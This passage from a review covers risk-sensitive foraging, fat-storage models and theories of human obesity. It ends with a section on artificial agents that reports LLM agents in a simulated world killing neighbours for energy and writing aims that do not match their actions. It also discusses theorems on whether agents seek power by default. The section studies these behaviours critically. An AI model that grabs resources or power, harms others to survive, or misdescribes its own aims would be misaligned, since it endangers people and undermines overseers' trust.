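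Scalar utility theory explains choices about waiting better than the budget rule does. Animals almost always prefer a variable delay before food to a fixed one, according to *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*. In the worked example, a wait of either 3 or 7 seconds seems shorter than a steady 5 seconds because its remembered median is 4.2. The budget rule predicts that preferences between variable and fixed delays will switch depending on the animal's reserves and the time left for foraging, but by 1997 no experimenter had found this switch.

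### Learning from too few visits

Animals must learn from experience what a feeder offers, and this can make them averse to variance even if they perceive amounts perfectly. In many models, an animal corrects its estimate of a feeder by a fraction of its *prediction error*, the difference between what it received and what it expected. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, explain that these errors shrink at a steady feeder but stay large at a variable one, so the animal remains uncertain about the variable feeder for longer.

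Suppose a bird expects four seeds from each of two feeders and, after each visit, corrects its estimate for that feeder by half the error. One feeder always gives four, so its estimate never changes. The other gives none or eight, and one empty visit cuts its estimate from four to two. A run of full visits raises the estimate towards eight, but the next empty visit halves it to less than four.

If the bird always goes to the feeder with the higher estimate, it leaves the variable feeder after its first empty visit and never returns. Of the birds that start there, half leave after one visit and 97% leave within five. These birds avoid the variable feeder because they have stopped collecting the evidence that would correct their estimates, not because they dislike variance. A bird that tries the other feeder now and then would make this mistake less often.

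This account predicts that animals will stay after a win and leave after a loss, as many do. But a bird that learned about delays in the same way would also abandon a feeder after one long wait, and so would avoid variable delays, which animals prefer. The simple version therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that animals value immediate food far more than delayed food.

Learning does not always lead to risk aversion either. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, describe monkeys that preferred a gamble between a large and a small squirt of juice to a medium squirt, even when they won only a third of the time and so received less on average. They also preferred the gamble to an option that gave the same two squirts in strict alternation, so the unpredictability itself must have been part of the attraction.

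Heilbronner and Hayden think the experiments encouraged monkeys to gamble by giving tiny rewards, repeating trials rapidly and having the monkeys learn from results. Each squirt was about 1/2,000 of a monkey's daily intake, and the preference for gambling disappeared when the researchers lengthened the gap between trials to 90 seconds. In a later study, rhesus monkeys that foraged in a large enclosure avoided variance.

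The budget rule also explains the monkeys' choices poorly because luck evens out over many trials. In 1,000 visits to a feeder that gives none or eight seeds, an animal collects 4,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 126, or 3%. Gambling can change its chance of getting enough food by much only if its needs are within a few percent of what it expects to get.

### What hungry animals have chosen

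The energy budget rule has weak support. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 experiments found the predicted switch in risk preference when researchers changed the animals' energy budgets. Lim and colleagues count only eight of the same 35 that found the consistent aversion to variance predicted by scalar utility theory, so neither explanation fits even a third of the experiments.

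Body size may explain some of the failures. Lim and colleagues note that experiments contradicting the rule tended to use larger species than the supporting ones did. A junco may die after one bad day, but a larger animal can survive until a better one. Most of the experiments therefore test whether the rule applies beyond the small winter birds it was meant for, and it usually doesn't seem to.

One of the clearest contrary results comes from mice. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* (2011), Leblond, Fan and colleagues trained mice to press two levers for sugar water. One gave 0.01 ml every time, and the other gave a larger drink less often, such as 0.08 ml on one press in eight. The mice used both levers equally when they had free access to food and water, but preferred the reliable lever when deprived of either. In the water-deprived mice,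 this preference faded as they drank and was gone about 40 minutes into the hour-long session.

Leblond and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the budget rule if deprivation means a negative energy budget. That assumption is questionable because the rule concerns whether an animal expects to fall short of what it needs by nightfall, and a thirsty mouse does not necessarily expect to run out of energy. A lever that delivers a drink one time in eight also makes a mouse wait longer for its first drink, so the deprived mice may have been avoiding the delay. The experiment is better evidence against the simpler idea that hunger makes animals gamble.

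Two 2025 studies seem to disagree. In one, Garcia and Wikenheiser let four rats move between two arenas where sugar pellets fell less often the longer a rat stayed. Pellets fell singly in one arena, and in pairs but half as often in the other. When moving between arenas took 5 seconds, the rats spent less time in the arena with pairs, the more variable one. When it took 30 seconds, they spent equal time in both.

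In Garcia and Wikenheiser's experiment, rats avoided variance less when food was harder to get. They say this contradicts the budget rule, but the rule favours more variance when food is short, so the change is in the predicted direction, although the rats never came to prefer the variable arena. The experiment is not a strong test either way, because the longer delay reduced a rat's intake by only about nine pellets a session, or a third of a gram, and the researchers topped up every rat's food to keep its weight steady.

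The lizard experiment found a full switch from preferring constant food to preferring variable food when the animals went longer without eating. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, offered 46 wild-caught Indian lizards a choice between a dish that always held two mealworms and one that held either none or four. Lizards tested every day chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that went 48 hours without food between test days chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times.

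Neither scalar utility theory nor the simple learning model predicts that hungry lizards prefer variance. But each group chose its favoured dish only about 57% of the time, and the researchers did not measure the animals' energy budgets. Both groups ate about the same number of mealworms, although the starved group took three times as many days. The two groups' changes in body mass did not differ significantly. The starved lizards may therefore have been hungry without being in danger of running out of energy.

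Andrews, Nettle and colleagues (2018) offered starlings a choice between two pellets and a gamble that gave one pellet two-thirds of the time and four the rest (*A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*). The birds that gained more weight chose the gamble more often, the opposite of what the budget rule suggests. However, all the birds had unlimited food for four hours every afternoon, so a bird that lost a gamble ate only slightly less that morning.

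The researchers also expected birds with a shorter life expectancy to gamble more, because an animal that may not live long has less to gain by waiting. They estimated life expectancy from how much the birds' telomeres had shortened early in life. But birds whose telomeres had shortened more avoided variance more, so the results didn't support this explanation either.

Small changes in presentation can affect whether an animal gambles. Gorillas and orangutans preferred a gamble when researchers hid the reward under one of several cups, but not when they used a single cup with the same odds. A preference found in an experiment may therefore depend as much on the procedure as on the animal's reserves.

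Some researchers expect species from unpredictable environments to be more willing to gamble, but Houston and Rosenström doubt this. The idea has led to opposite predictions: one group expected chimpanzees to prefer variable rewards because their food in the wild is uncertain, and another expected lemurs to avoid them because food in Madagascar is uncertain. Houston and Rosenström think such species are more likely to evolve ways to cope with uncertainty, such as using less energy or hoarding food. This fits the rest of the evidence on storage, since an animal with a good reserve rarely has to gamble. Weak support for gambling is not evidence against the starvation–predation trade-off, which concerns how much to store.

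### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could compare the explanations by changing an animal's needs, its experience or the kind of variance, one at a time.

| Experiment | Energy budget rule | Scalar utility theory | Learning from few visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal a colder night, so that a lean bird expects to fall short | Switch to the variable source | No switch | No switch |
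| Record what the animal does after an empty visit | Never leave because of the loss | No change once memory is stable | Leave |
| Make the animal visit both sources equally often before it chooses | No change | No change | Aversion shrinks |
| Match geometric means instead of averages | Depends on needs | Little or no preference | Depends on the visits it has made |

The first experiment needs a small bird whose food intake and overnight energy use the researchers have measured, so that they know how far it is from its requirement. That gap should be no more than about one standard deviation of the variable food source, because the bird's choice between sources hardly matters beyond that.

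The hardest part of such an experiment is making the danger real without letting birds die. In the worked example, a bird that expects 90 units and feeds steadily falls short on 98% of nights, so the researchers would have to feed it after dusk. A bird that always receives this meal may learn that a shortfall does no harm, and so have no reason to gamble. Each bird should therefore face the cold afternoon only once or twice, so the experiment needs many birds.

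Researchers could use the same method to test whether stored food affects gambling. They could let chickadees hide seeds, secretly remove the seeds from half of the territories, and show half of the birds in those territories that their caches were gone. All of the birds would have equal fat reserves and the same feeders. If the budget rule is right, the birds that know their caches are gone should start gambling earlier on a cold afternoon than those that still expect to find them.

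## Why reserve limits fail when food is always abundant

An animal that keeps its reserves near an optimum should stop fattening at that level, however much food is left. Captive greenfinches stay lean, but many humans, pets and laboratory animals do not. Among American adults, 40.3% are obese, according to *From pantry to physiology*, a review of research on food insecurity. Obesity means a *body mass index* (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more, which is about 87 kg or more for someone 1.70 m tall.

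### A storage rule for short gluts

Most models of fat storage focus on what an animal should do when food is short or unreliable. In *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015) asked what an animal should do during a rare, short glut, such as when trees are fruiting.

Their animal can die because its reserves are too low, because a predator catches it while it forages, or because its own fat makes it ill. If x is its fat, its death rate in ordinary conditions is

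A(x) = μ(1 + φx) / (γ − ψ + 1) + κx³ + ρ/x

The first term is predation, where μ is the density of predators and φ is how much fat hampers escape. An animal gains energy at a rate γ while it forages and uses it at a rate ψ, both measured against its resting use. To keep its weight steady, it has to forage for 1/(γ − ψ + 1) of its time, which is an eighth if γ is 10 and ψ is 3. The term κx³ is the danger of fat to health, which rises ever faster, and ρ/x is the danger of low reserves. An animal resting in a safe place faces only the last two:

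R(x) = κx³ + ρ/x

In ordinary conditions the animal should hold its fat at the level where A(x) is lowest, which balances starvation, predation and a health cost. During a glut it can fatten quickly and safely. Afterwards it can rest and live on the extra fat until it returns to its normal level.

Each extra bit of fat lengthens the rest, and the animal spends the added time at its heaviest. This is worthwhile as long as resting at that weight is less dangerous than ordinary life. The animal should therefore fatten until the two are equally dangerous:

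R(glut level) = A(normal level)

In an example from McNamara and his co-authors, the best reserve level is 0.20 in ordinary life and 0.50 during a glut, in the model's arbitrary units. At 0.30, a resting animal dies at a rate of 60 per 100,000 per unit of time, compared with 145 in ordinary life, so it should keep eating.

### What the rule does when the glut never ends

Where food is always plentiful, an animal with this rule refills its reserves to 0.50 units whenever they fall. It never has to live on them, so it stays at a weight that its ancestors reached only briefly. It no longer meets predators, but its risk of dying from its fat is almost as high as its ancestors' risk of dying from all dangers combined.

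The next table gives the results of the model's equations for several cases. Deaths are per 100,000 animals per unit of time.

| Case | Normal level | Glut level | All deaths, ordinary life | Deaths from fat, endless glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.20 | 0.50 | 145 | 126 |
| Twice as many predators | 0.17 | 0.60 | 231 | 215 |
| Fat half as harmful to health | 0.22 | 0.63 | 141 | 125 |
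| Fat a tenth as harmful to health | 0.26 | 1.08 | 135 | 126 |
| No danger from low reserves | 0 | 0.40 | 63 | 63 |

More predators make the animal leaner in ordinary life but fatter in a glut, because resting safely is more valuable. Making fat less harmful barely reduces deaths in an endless glut, because the animal then carries more of it. McNamara and colleagues use this to explain why natural selection has not made obesity harmless. Fat was harmful only briefly after rare gluts, so there was little selection to reduce the harm, and any reduction would have made animals fatter.

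In the last row the animal has no risk of starving, yet it still fattens to 0.40 units, so famine is not essential to the explanation. The fat is useful mainly because it lets the animal stay out of danger.

The result depends on resting being safer than foraging, since otherwise the animal would gain nothing by fattening beyond its normal level. It also assumes that past gluts were too short for selection to shape a separate response to long ones. An animal that could tell the glut would never end would have no reason to store fat for a rest, because it could eat safely the next day too.

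McNamara and colleagues also assume that fat is harmful immediately. If the harm instead builds up over years, as it often does in humans, a few fat weeks would do very little damage. The best fat level during a glut would then probably be even higher, and an endless glut more damaging. They say that gradual harm needs a new model.

The assumption that animals fatten almost instantly is less plausible for humans. To store a year's energy during a month-long harvest, a person would have to eat about 13 times their daily needs. Hunter-gatherers seldom become obese, so natural selection can rarely have acted on how people behave at very high weights. McNamara and colleagues reply that their model is conceptual, and that the drawback of foraging could be less time to compete for mates rather than death by predation.

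The lean greenfinches are another difficulty for the model, which predicts that animals with unlimited food will fatten. A small bird may stay lean because it is not safe enough at rest for extra fat to be worth carrying, or because fat would hamper it too much when it next has to fly.

### Thrifty genes

In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed the *thrifty gene hypothesis*, which was mainly about diabetes. He suggested that famines had favoured genes that made people "exceptionally efficient in the intake and/or utilization of food", as *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* recounts. Those genes would cause disease once food became easy to get, which could explain why diabetes is so common in populations that industrialised recently.

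The best argument for the hypothesis is that being too lean is usually more dangerous than being too fat, so selection should favour a margin of safety. The main objection is that famines were probably too rare to select for fatness, and probably killed the wrong age groups. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, argue that famine became a regular danger only after farming began, about 10,000 years ago. If a catastrophic famine comes every 150 years or so, there have been fewer than 70 since then. Most of the dead were children under five and adults over 40, and there is no evidence that survivors had been fatter.

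Higginson and colleagues argue in response that starvation can shape how much fat animals store even when few die of it. This is a good reply to the claim that too few people starved, but it doesn't address the claim that fatter people survived no better. Others argue that shortages matter mainly because they stop lean women from having children, an effect that death records would not show.

Genetic evidence is also weak. Strong selection leaves a recognisable pattern in the DNA around a favoured gene. Wang and Speakman found no more of this pattern in 112 genes linked to obesity than in a random sample of other genes. According to *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution*, five of nine signs of selection at BMI genes favoured leanness. Three of the other four dated from more than 30,000 years ago, long before farming.

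The most promising candidate for a thrifty gene was a variant of *CREBRF* that makes up about a quarter of copies of the gene in Samoa but is rare elsewhere. People who carry it have a higher BMI but are less likely to develop diabetes, and Speakman and Elmquist cite later work suggesting that the variant adds lean tissue rather than fat.

### An upper limit that decayed

John Speakman, a biologist, thinks that the body has a lower and an upper limit on fat instead of a single target. It resists losing weight below the lower limit and gaining weight above the upper one, but lets weight vary between them. On this view, predators set the upper limit. Three or four million years ago, some of our ancestors weighed only 25–35 kg, and chemical traces in fossils suggest that a large cat, *Dinofelis*, ate them, according to *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic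 perspective*.

By two million years ago, *Homo erectus* was larger, lived in groups and used tools and fire. Speakman argues that predators then stopped removing mutations that raised the upper limit on body fat. By chance, some people inherited more of these mutations than others, an idea he calls the *drifty gene hypothesis*. When food later became cheap and abundant, people could fatten up to whatever limit they had inherited.

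The hypothesis explains well why people with access to the same food differ so much in weight. If obesity had been an advantage, nearly everyone should have inherited the tendency. Work on leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, also suggests that the body responds differently to losing and gaining weight. A fall in leptin makes people very hungry, but giving extra leptin to people who already have enough reduces their weight only modestly.

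The main objection comes from Higginson and colleagues, in whose model an animal's two thresholds both depend on the dangers of starvation and predation. When they made predation a hundred times rarer, both thresholds rose together. The whole population became fatter, but without the long tail of very fat individuals that human populations have. They also found that Speakman's genetic model no longer matched human BMI when both thresholds could drift. Speakman and Elmquist reply that the thresholds move together only because of the assumptions in Higginson's model.

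The two sides are partly answering different questions. Higginson and colleagues calculate where natural selection would put the limits, while Speakman describes how a limit decays once selection no longer maintains it. Higginson and colleagues also find that selection against excess fat is weak, which makes this decay more plausible, and they accept that mutations that weaken the control of overeating may persist.

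Speakman and Elmquist report that among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men carry enough fat to live without food for about three weeks and women for about six. Some very obese people have enough for more than a year, and doctors have supervised a fast of 382 days. In the formula for a small bird, each tenfold fall in the danger of carrying fat adds only 0.58 g to a best reserve of 1.32 g, so a reserve nine times as large would take about 18 such falls. If human reserves follow a similar curve, losing our predators would not by itself make obesity the best strategy. In that case, either a control on fat has decayed or an old rule for storing fat is responding badly to new conditions.

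### Who becomes obese

These explanations differ about who should become fat when food is plentiful.

| Explanation | Who should become obese | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty genes | People who inherited genes that famine favoured | Little sign of selection for such genes |
| Decayed upper limit | People who inherited more mutations in the limit | Obesity differs with wealth and country |
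| Rule for short gluts | Nearly everyone | Many people in rich countries stay lean |
| Insurance | People whose food supply is uncertain | The link is weak or absent in many groups |

In *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016) argue from the pattern of obesity that abundant food alone does not explain it. In 2014, 33.7% of adults were obese in the United States, 19.4% in Switzerland and 3.3% in Japan, although most people in all three countries can get plenty of energy-rich food. Within rich countries, poorer people, especially women, are more often obese. McNamara and colleagues speculate that people may differ in how dangerous they unconsciously perceive the world to be.

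Nettle and colleagues instead favour the insurance hypothesis, that people, like starlings, store more fat when food is uncertain. To test it, they combined 125 studies of food insecurity and body weight. Food-insecure people were more likely to have a high body weight, but the link was reliable only among adult women in high-income countries.

Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, put the odds of being overweight or obese at 21% higher for food-insecure people overall, and about 50% higher for food-insecure women in high-income countries. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so if 40% of food-secure women were overweight or obese, odds 50% higher would mean that 50% of food-insecure women were. This difference is moderate, but larger than the one linked to the best-known common gene variant for obesity, in *FTO*.

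Research outside the richest countries makes it less certain that food insecurity is linked to excess weight only in women. *Association between food insecurity and chronic noncommunicable diseases in Brazil*, a systematic review, found links with overweight in both sexes. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, from an upper-middle-income country, found more obesity among people with severe food insecurity and no significant difference between the sexes.

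One reason women might respond more, under Nettle and colleagues' model, is that extra fat may harm them less than it harms men. If so, women should add more fat when food becomes uncertain. In the worked formula, lower harm from fat increases the response to longer shortages but not to more frequent ones. If fat is four times as dangerous, making shortages longer (halving k) adds about a third less to the bird's best reserve, but doubling their frequency adds the same amount as before.

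Men may also respond to food insecurity without a change in weight. Bateson and colleagues cite a study that followed children over time and found that girls who became food-insecure gained weight without eating more, while boys kept their weight on less food. Both sexes may have been using less energy.

A more severe food shortage is not always associated with more body fat. In *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States*, moderate food insecurity was associated with 48% higher odds of obesity, but severe food insecurity had no significant association. People may need spare food at least some of the time to store fat. Similarly, starlings gained weight when their feeding time was cut by 29% but lost weight when it was cut by 40%.

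### Does uncertain food cause the weight gain?

Poverty could cause both food insecurity and obesity without either affecting the other. Obesity could also lead to food insecurity, if related illness reduces what a person earns. *Structural Food Environments and the Food Insecurity–Obesity Relationship* (Ampofo, Apprey and Amoako, 2026) points out that most studies measure people only once, so they cannot show whether food insecurity or obesity came first.

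The Brazilian study *Long-term effect of food insecurity on body weight gain and metabolic risk* is more useful because it followed people in a poor, semi-arid region for 11 years. Long-term exposure to mild or severe food insecurity was associated with weight gain in adults under 60 but not in older people. This makes it less likely that obesity came before food insecurity, but poverty could still explain both the food insecurity and the weight gain.

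Ampofo and colleagues favour an explanation based on food prices, which does not require an evolved response to uncertainty. Ultra-processed products, which are factory-made and high in sugar, starch and fat, often provide the most calories for the money. A household that runs short buys more of them, and its members can gain weight while lacking vitamins and minerals.

A randomised trial showed that ultra-processed food makes people eat more, which gives this explanation some support. But food-insecure women in rich countries generally do not report eating more in total than other women. These reports may be misleading, because heavier people tend to under-report what they eat. When researchers let American adults eat freely from vending machines for three days, the food-insecure ones ate about 700 kcal a day more than the others. As Bateson and Pepper note, food-insecure people may eat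 more when food is free but be unable to at home.

Irregular meals may also affect how much energy people use. In one set of experiments, women spent two weeks eating either six meals a day or a number that varied from three to nine, with the same total energy. Their bodies used less energy processing food when meals were irregular. The women did not gain a significant amount of weight, though two weeks may be too short to see a change. They also knew the schedule in advance, so the experiments tested irregularity rather than uncertainty.

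In another experiment, which changed only what people expected, women who watched a video about food shortages caused by climate change then preferred more energy-rich foods than women who watched an unrelated video. This supports the idea that a cue of scarcity can change appetite, but the researchers did not test whether the women ate more or gained weight.

No one has yet experimentally imposed food insecurity on people, with both its shortages and its worry, and measured their weight. An ethical test could instead reduce uncertainty. Researchers could take families with irregular incomes and pay a random half of them the same yearly total in regular weekly amounts. If uncertainty causes weight gain, those families should gain less than the others. Researchers would also have to record what the families bought, because regular pay might improve their diet.

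Even if the insurance hypothesis is right, it probably explains only part of human obesity. Starlings gain little weight when food becomes unreliable, and Bateson and Pepper say that this is not a model of obesity. They suggest a response that once added a useful reserve may now add too much fat because food is so rich in energy.

### An old rule in a new environment

In McNamara and colleagues' model, the animal still follows the rule that served its ancestors, and it dies at the same rate. But an animal adapted to resting safely beside constant food would hold only 0.24 units of fat and have a death rate of 55 per 100,000, compared with 145 under the old rule, even if low reserves were as dangerous as before. In Speakman's account, by contrast, the control itself has deteriorated. Both accounts fit the observation that people were lean when food was hard to get, so their leanness then is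 poor evidence that people have a strong internal limit on fat.

To test whether an animal has an internal limit on its fat, researchers have to remove the external limits by giving it safe, unlimited food for a long time. Greenfinches stay lean under those conditions, but many humans do not. One likely reason is that a small bird has to fly with its fat every day, so selection has had many chances to act against birds that carry too much. For most of human history, too few people became fat for selection to act on them in the same way.

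The old rule also responds to cues, such as a full larder or a missed meal, that once predicted future food supply. A missed meal used to mean that food was scarce. In a rich country, it may mean that a household has run out of money a few days before payday, while cheap, energy-dense food is on sale nearby. The same response then adds more fat than the shortage requires.

McNamara and colleagues conclude that efforts to change individual behaviour will fail while food remains constantly abundant. Their model doesn't fully support this conclusion because it leaves out learning and deliberate self-control. The model supports a narrower prediction, that people will tend to regain lost weight if their surroundings and appetite stay the same.

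## What animal storage does and does not predict for artificial agents

Natural selection has shaped how much a tit stores, while training shapes how much is stored by an artificial agent, such as a program that gathers food in a simulated world. Many such agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The person who writes the reward rule therefore has much of the influence over an agent's storage that hawks and snowstorms have over a bird's.

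### Agents that learned to carry a surplus

In an early example from DeepMind, Google's AI company, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in a simulated fruit market (*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Apple farmers could pick apples easily but earned more by eating bananas, and the reverse was true for banana farmers. Each agent had a fullness level that started at 30, fell by one at every time step and returned to 30 when the agent ate any fruit. At zero, the agent lost one point per step until it ate.

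With this hunger penalty, apple farmers learned to carry spare apples, and banana farmers spare bananas. When the researchers removed the penalty, agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average. A spare fruit in this world covers 30 steps without food, so even one or two help protect against a shortage.

Agents also carried fruit to trade it. In a third version, the researchers kept the hunger penalty switched off and prevented farmers from picking the other kind of fruit. At first, these agents ate almost everything they picked. After about 30 million steps of training they began to trade, and at about the same time they began to carry a surplus to exchange. The bird models do not include this use for a store. Because an artificial agent may hold goods for trade, a surplus is weak evidence that it is guarding against shortage.

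Agents do not always learn to meet a need that the rules give them. With an older learning algorithm, 8 of 16 agents never scored better than an agent that stood still and went hungry for the whole session.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a harsher world called ForageWorld, with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators near the food. At each step an agent received

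reward = 0.1 × (1 + S)

where S gains 1 for each of health, food, drink and energy that is above half its maximum, and loses 1 for each that is below. An agent with all four above half earns 0.5 a step, and one with only food below half earns 0.3. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four are above half, which does not match the formula they print. On either version, a full stomach earns no more than one that is just over half full.

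They chose this rule so that agents would keep a buffer without overeating. The trained agents survived for a long time with balanced resource levels and ate about once every 95 steps. This resembles the behavior of a bird that stops well short of its largest possible store, but the researchers built the stopping point into the reward. The agents still had to learn how far above half to stay, since an agent at just over half soon falls below it if the next cow is far away. They also had to weigh danger, and tended not to return to places where they had met more predators.

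In a third experiment, described in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) gave each agent a satiety level from 0 to 100. The agent's reward at every moment equalled that level, so higher satiety was always better. Satiety fell steadily, and the agent died at zero. Good food added between 10 and 50 points, but anything above 100 was lost, so an agent at 80 that ate a 50-point item gained only 20.

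Some of the agents received their own satiety level as an input. When nearly full, they often stopped in front of food and ate it later. They wasted much less food and lived longer. Other agents had a memory, and analysis of their internal activity showed that they used it to estimate their satiety, but they did not learn to wait.

An agent that waits beside its food resembles a hoarder that leaves a seed under bark until it is hungry. But these agents were only trying to stay as full as possible without wasting food above the ceiling. They were not balancing two risks, because no predator made fullness dangerous. If Sokoloski and colleagues had raised the ceiling to 1,000, the reward would have favoured agents that held far more.

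### Language models in a world of scarce energy

Language models learn mainly by predicting human-written text, so researchers can place them in a simulation without first training them to forage. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for sugar. All eight date from May 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models.

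Staying still used 1 unit of energy per step, moving used 2, and reaching an energy source gave 50. Agents could also share energy, send messages, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions set no goal, but they included a warning that an agent would die if its energy ran out.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models showed a survival instinct. Their results cover several behaviours, however, and storing is only one of them.

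The agents clearly sought energy. GPT-4.1, working alone, collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. Even if it moved at every step, it would have had enough left to sit still for more than 2,000 steps. But energy in this world accumulates without limit unless an agent spends it, so a large balance shows only that the agent kept collecting, not that it was aiming for a reserve.

An agent that gives something up to keep its reserve is a better sign of storage. The reproduction experiment, which used only GPT-4o-mini, comes closest to showing this. Most agents reproduced soon after they reached 150 units, which left them almost nothing, but a minority waited until they had much more. Food was plentiful, so few agents died and a small reserve was probably safe.

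The agents that waited do not seem to have had a fixed target. Masumori and Ikegami fitted a curve relating each agent's average energy at reproduction to its variance:

variance = 1.06 × (average)^1.80

An agent that reproduced at 200 units on average would therefore vary by about 120 units from one time to the next. They compare this curve to Taylor's law, a pattern in the sizes of animal populations. An agent defending a particular reserve should reproduce at a similar level each time, but these agents did not.

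Some agents stopped seeking energy once they had plenty. In a later experiment with at most 60 agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled in the rich areas, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. In one record printed in the paper, an agent with 343 units and ten energy sources in view chose to stay where it was, although it had written in its notes that it was giving priority to accumulating energy. What a language model writes about its aims may therefore not match what it does.

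Two further experiments tested how agents behave when death is close. In the first, two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and there was no more to find. In the second, an agent had instructions to fetch a treasure beyond lethal poison.

| Model | Killed or tried to kill its neighbour | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 33% |
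| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All the attack rates are multiples of one-sixth, so each is probably based on six trials, and GPT-4o's 83% is probably five attacks in six trials. With so few trials, GPT-4o's true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

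Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83% to 17%. If there were six trials with the sentence and six without, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. If the effect is real, the model was responding partly to how the instructions described the situation. Neither experiment shows that agents store energy, since an agent with 20 units and no food has nothing to save.

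### If resources help with almost any goal

One argument for expecting artificial agents to accumulate resources is an analogy with biology. Bacteria and plants spread until they have used everything they can reach, unless something such as a predator stops them, so an artificial agent without predators might do the same.

The argument is strong for populations, because whatever copies itself fastest soon becomes common. But bacteria spread by turning food into more bacteria, and each one holds little. Reproduction can use resources that would otherwise be stored, as it did for the simulated agents that spent 150 units on offspring as soon as they had them. An individual animal may also stop storing while food remains, as captive greenfinches do. Biology therefore gives more reason to expect rising total resource use from agents that can copy themselves than a large reserve in each one.

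A second argument, which does not depend on biology, is that food, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so an agent may want them whatever else it wants. Tarsney (2025) tested this idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* it can choose from, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries plus others.

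Tarsney then supposes that we know nothing about the agent's goals, and so treats the value it places on each outcome as random. Such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, because it can still do everything it could have done in the other one, and for some goals it can do better. If the position improves its options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Having more of an all-purpose resource could improve its options this way, though Tarsney says that treating real resources like this is highly idealised.

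Body fat does not meet Tarsney's condition. Extra fat lets a bird survive a longer storm, but it may also prevent a fast escape. The fat bird and the lean bird then each have a lottery that the other lacks, so neither has more power in this sense, and the theorem does not determine whether a bird should prefer to be fat or lean. Similarly, an agent's resources count as more power only if holding them removes none of its options. This is an inference from Tarsney's definitions, as he does not discuss animals.

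He also proves that no single ranking of positions works for every kind of goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it choose one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
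|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good, three are bad | 33% | 50% |

A small bird in winter needs only enough reserves to survive the night, and almost any way of surviving will do. An agent whose goal has no upper limit, such as making as much of something as possible, has no comparable point at which it has enough.

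Another unit also usually adds less value as a store grows. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching its goal now and would have a 90% chance with more resources, but trying to get them might ruin its chances completely. It should try if the chance of ruin is below one in three. If it already has a 98% chance and more resources would raise it to 99%, it should try only if the chance of ruin is below about 1%. An agent with a limited goal should therefore become more cautious as its store grows.

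Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that a resource can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that a proof that agents will pursue power does not show how much power they will pursue, and for storage the main question is how much. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design agents, although designers choose what to reward.

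Tarsney accepts part of this and does not claim that real agents' goals will be anything like random. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so the general tendency still holds. He thinks the tendency is most predictive for an agent with a good chance of almost complete control, because such control helps with nearly every goal, and much less predictive where many powerful agents check one another and seeking power is risky.

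### If storing depends on a history of survival

The essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, argues that people wrongly expect artificial agents to behave like animals. Every living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Animals that ran out of reserves before then left no descendants, so the urge to survive shapes everything an animal does.

Training an AI system instead selects for how well it predicts text or performs tasks, by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An unsuccessful version does not die out, because training continues from its parameters. The essay compares this to breeding domestic animals, where people select for usefulness rather than survival in the wild. A modern system may also consist of many models that start up for a task and then stop, leaving no lasting individual to store anything for.

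On this view, an AI system has no basic drive to hoard. The essay accepts that a system can still behave as if it had one, because it learned from human writing, was rewarded for such behaviour in reinforcement learning, or was built to pursue lasting goals. It also accepts that the argument about useful resources is correct for systems that do pursue final goals, but claims that such behaviour depends on particular design choices, which people can change.

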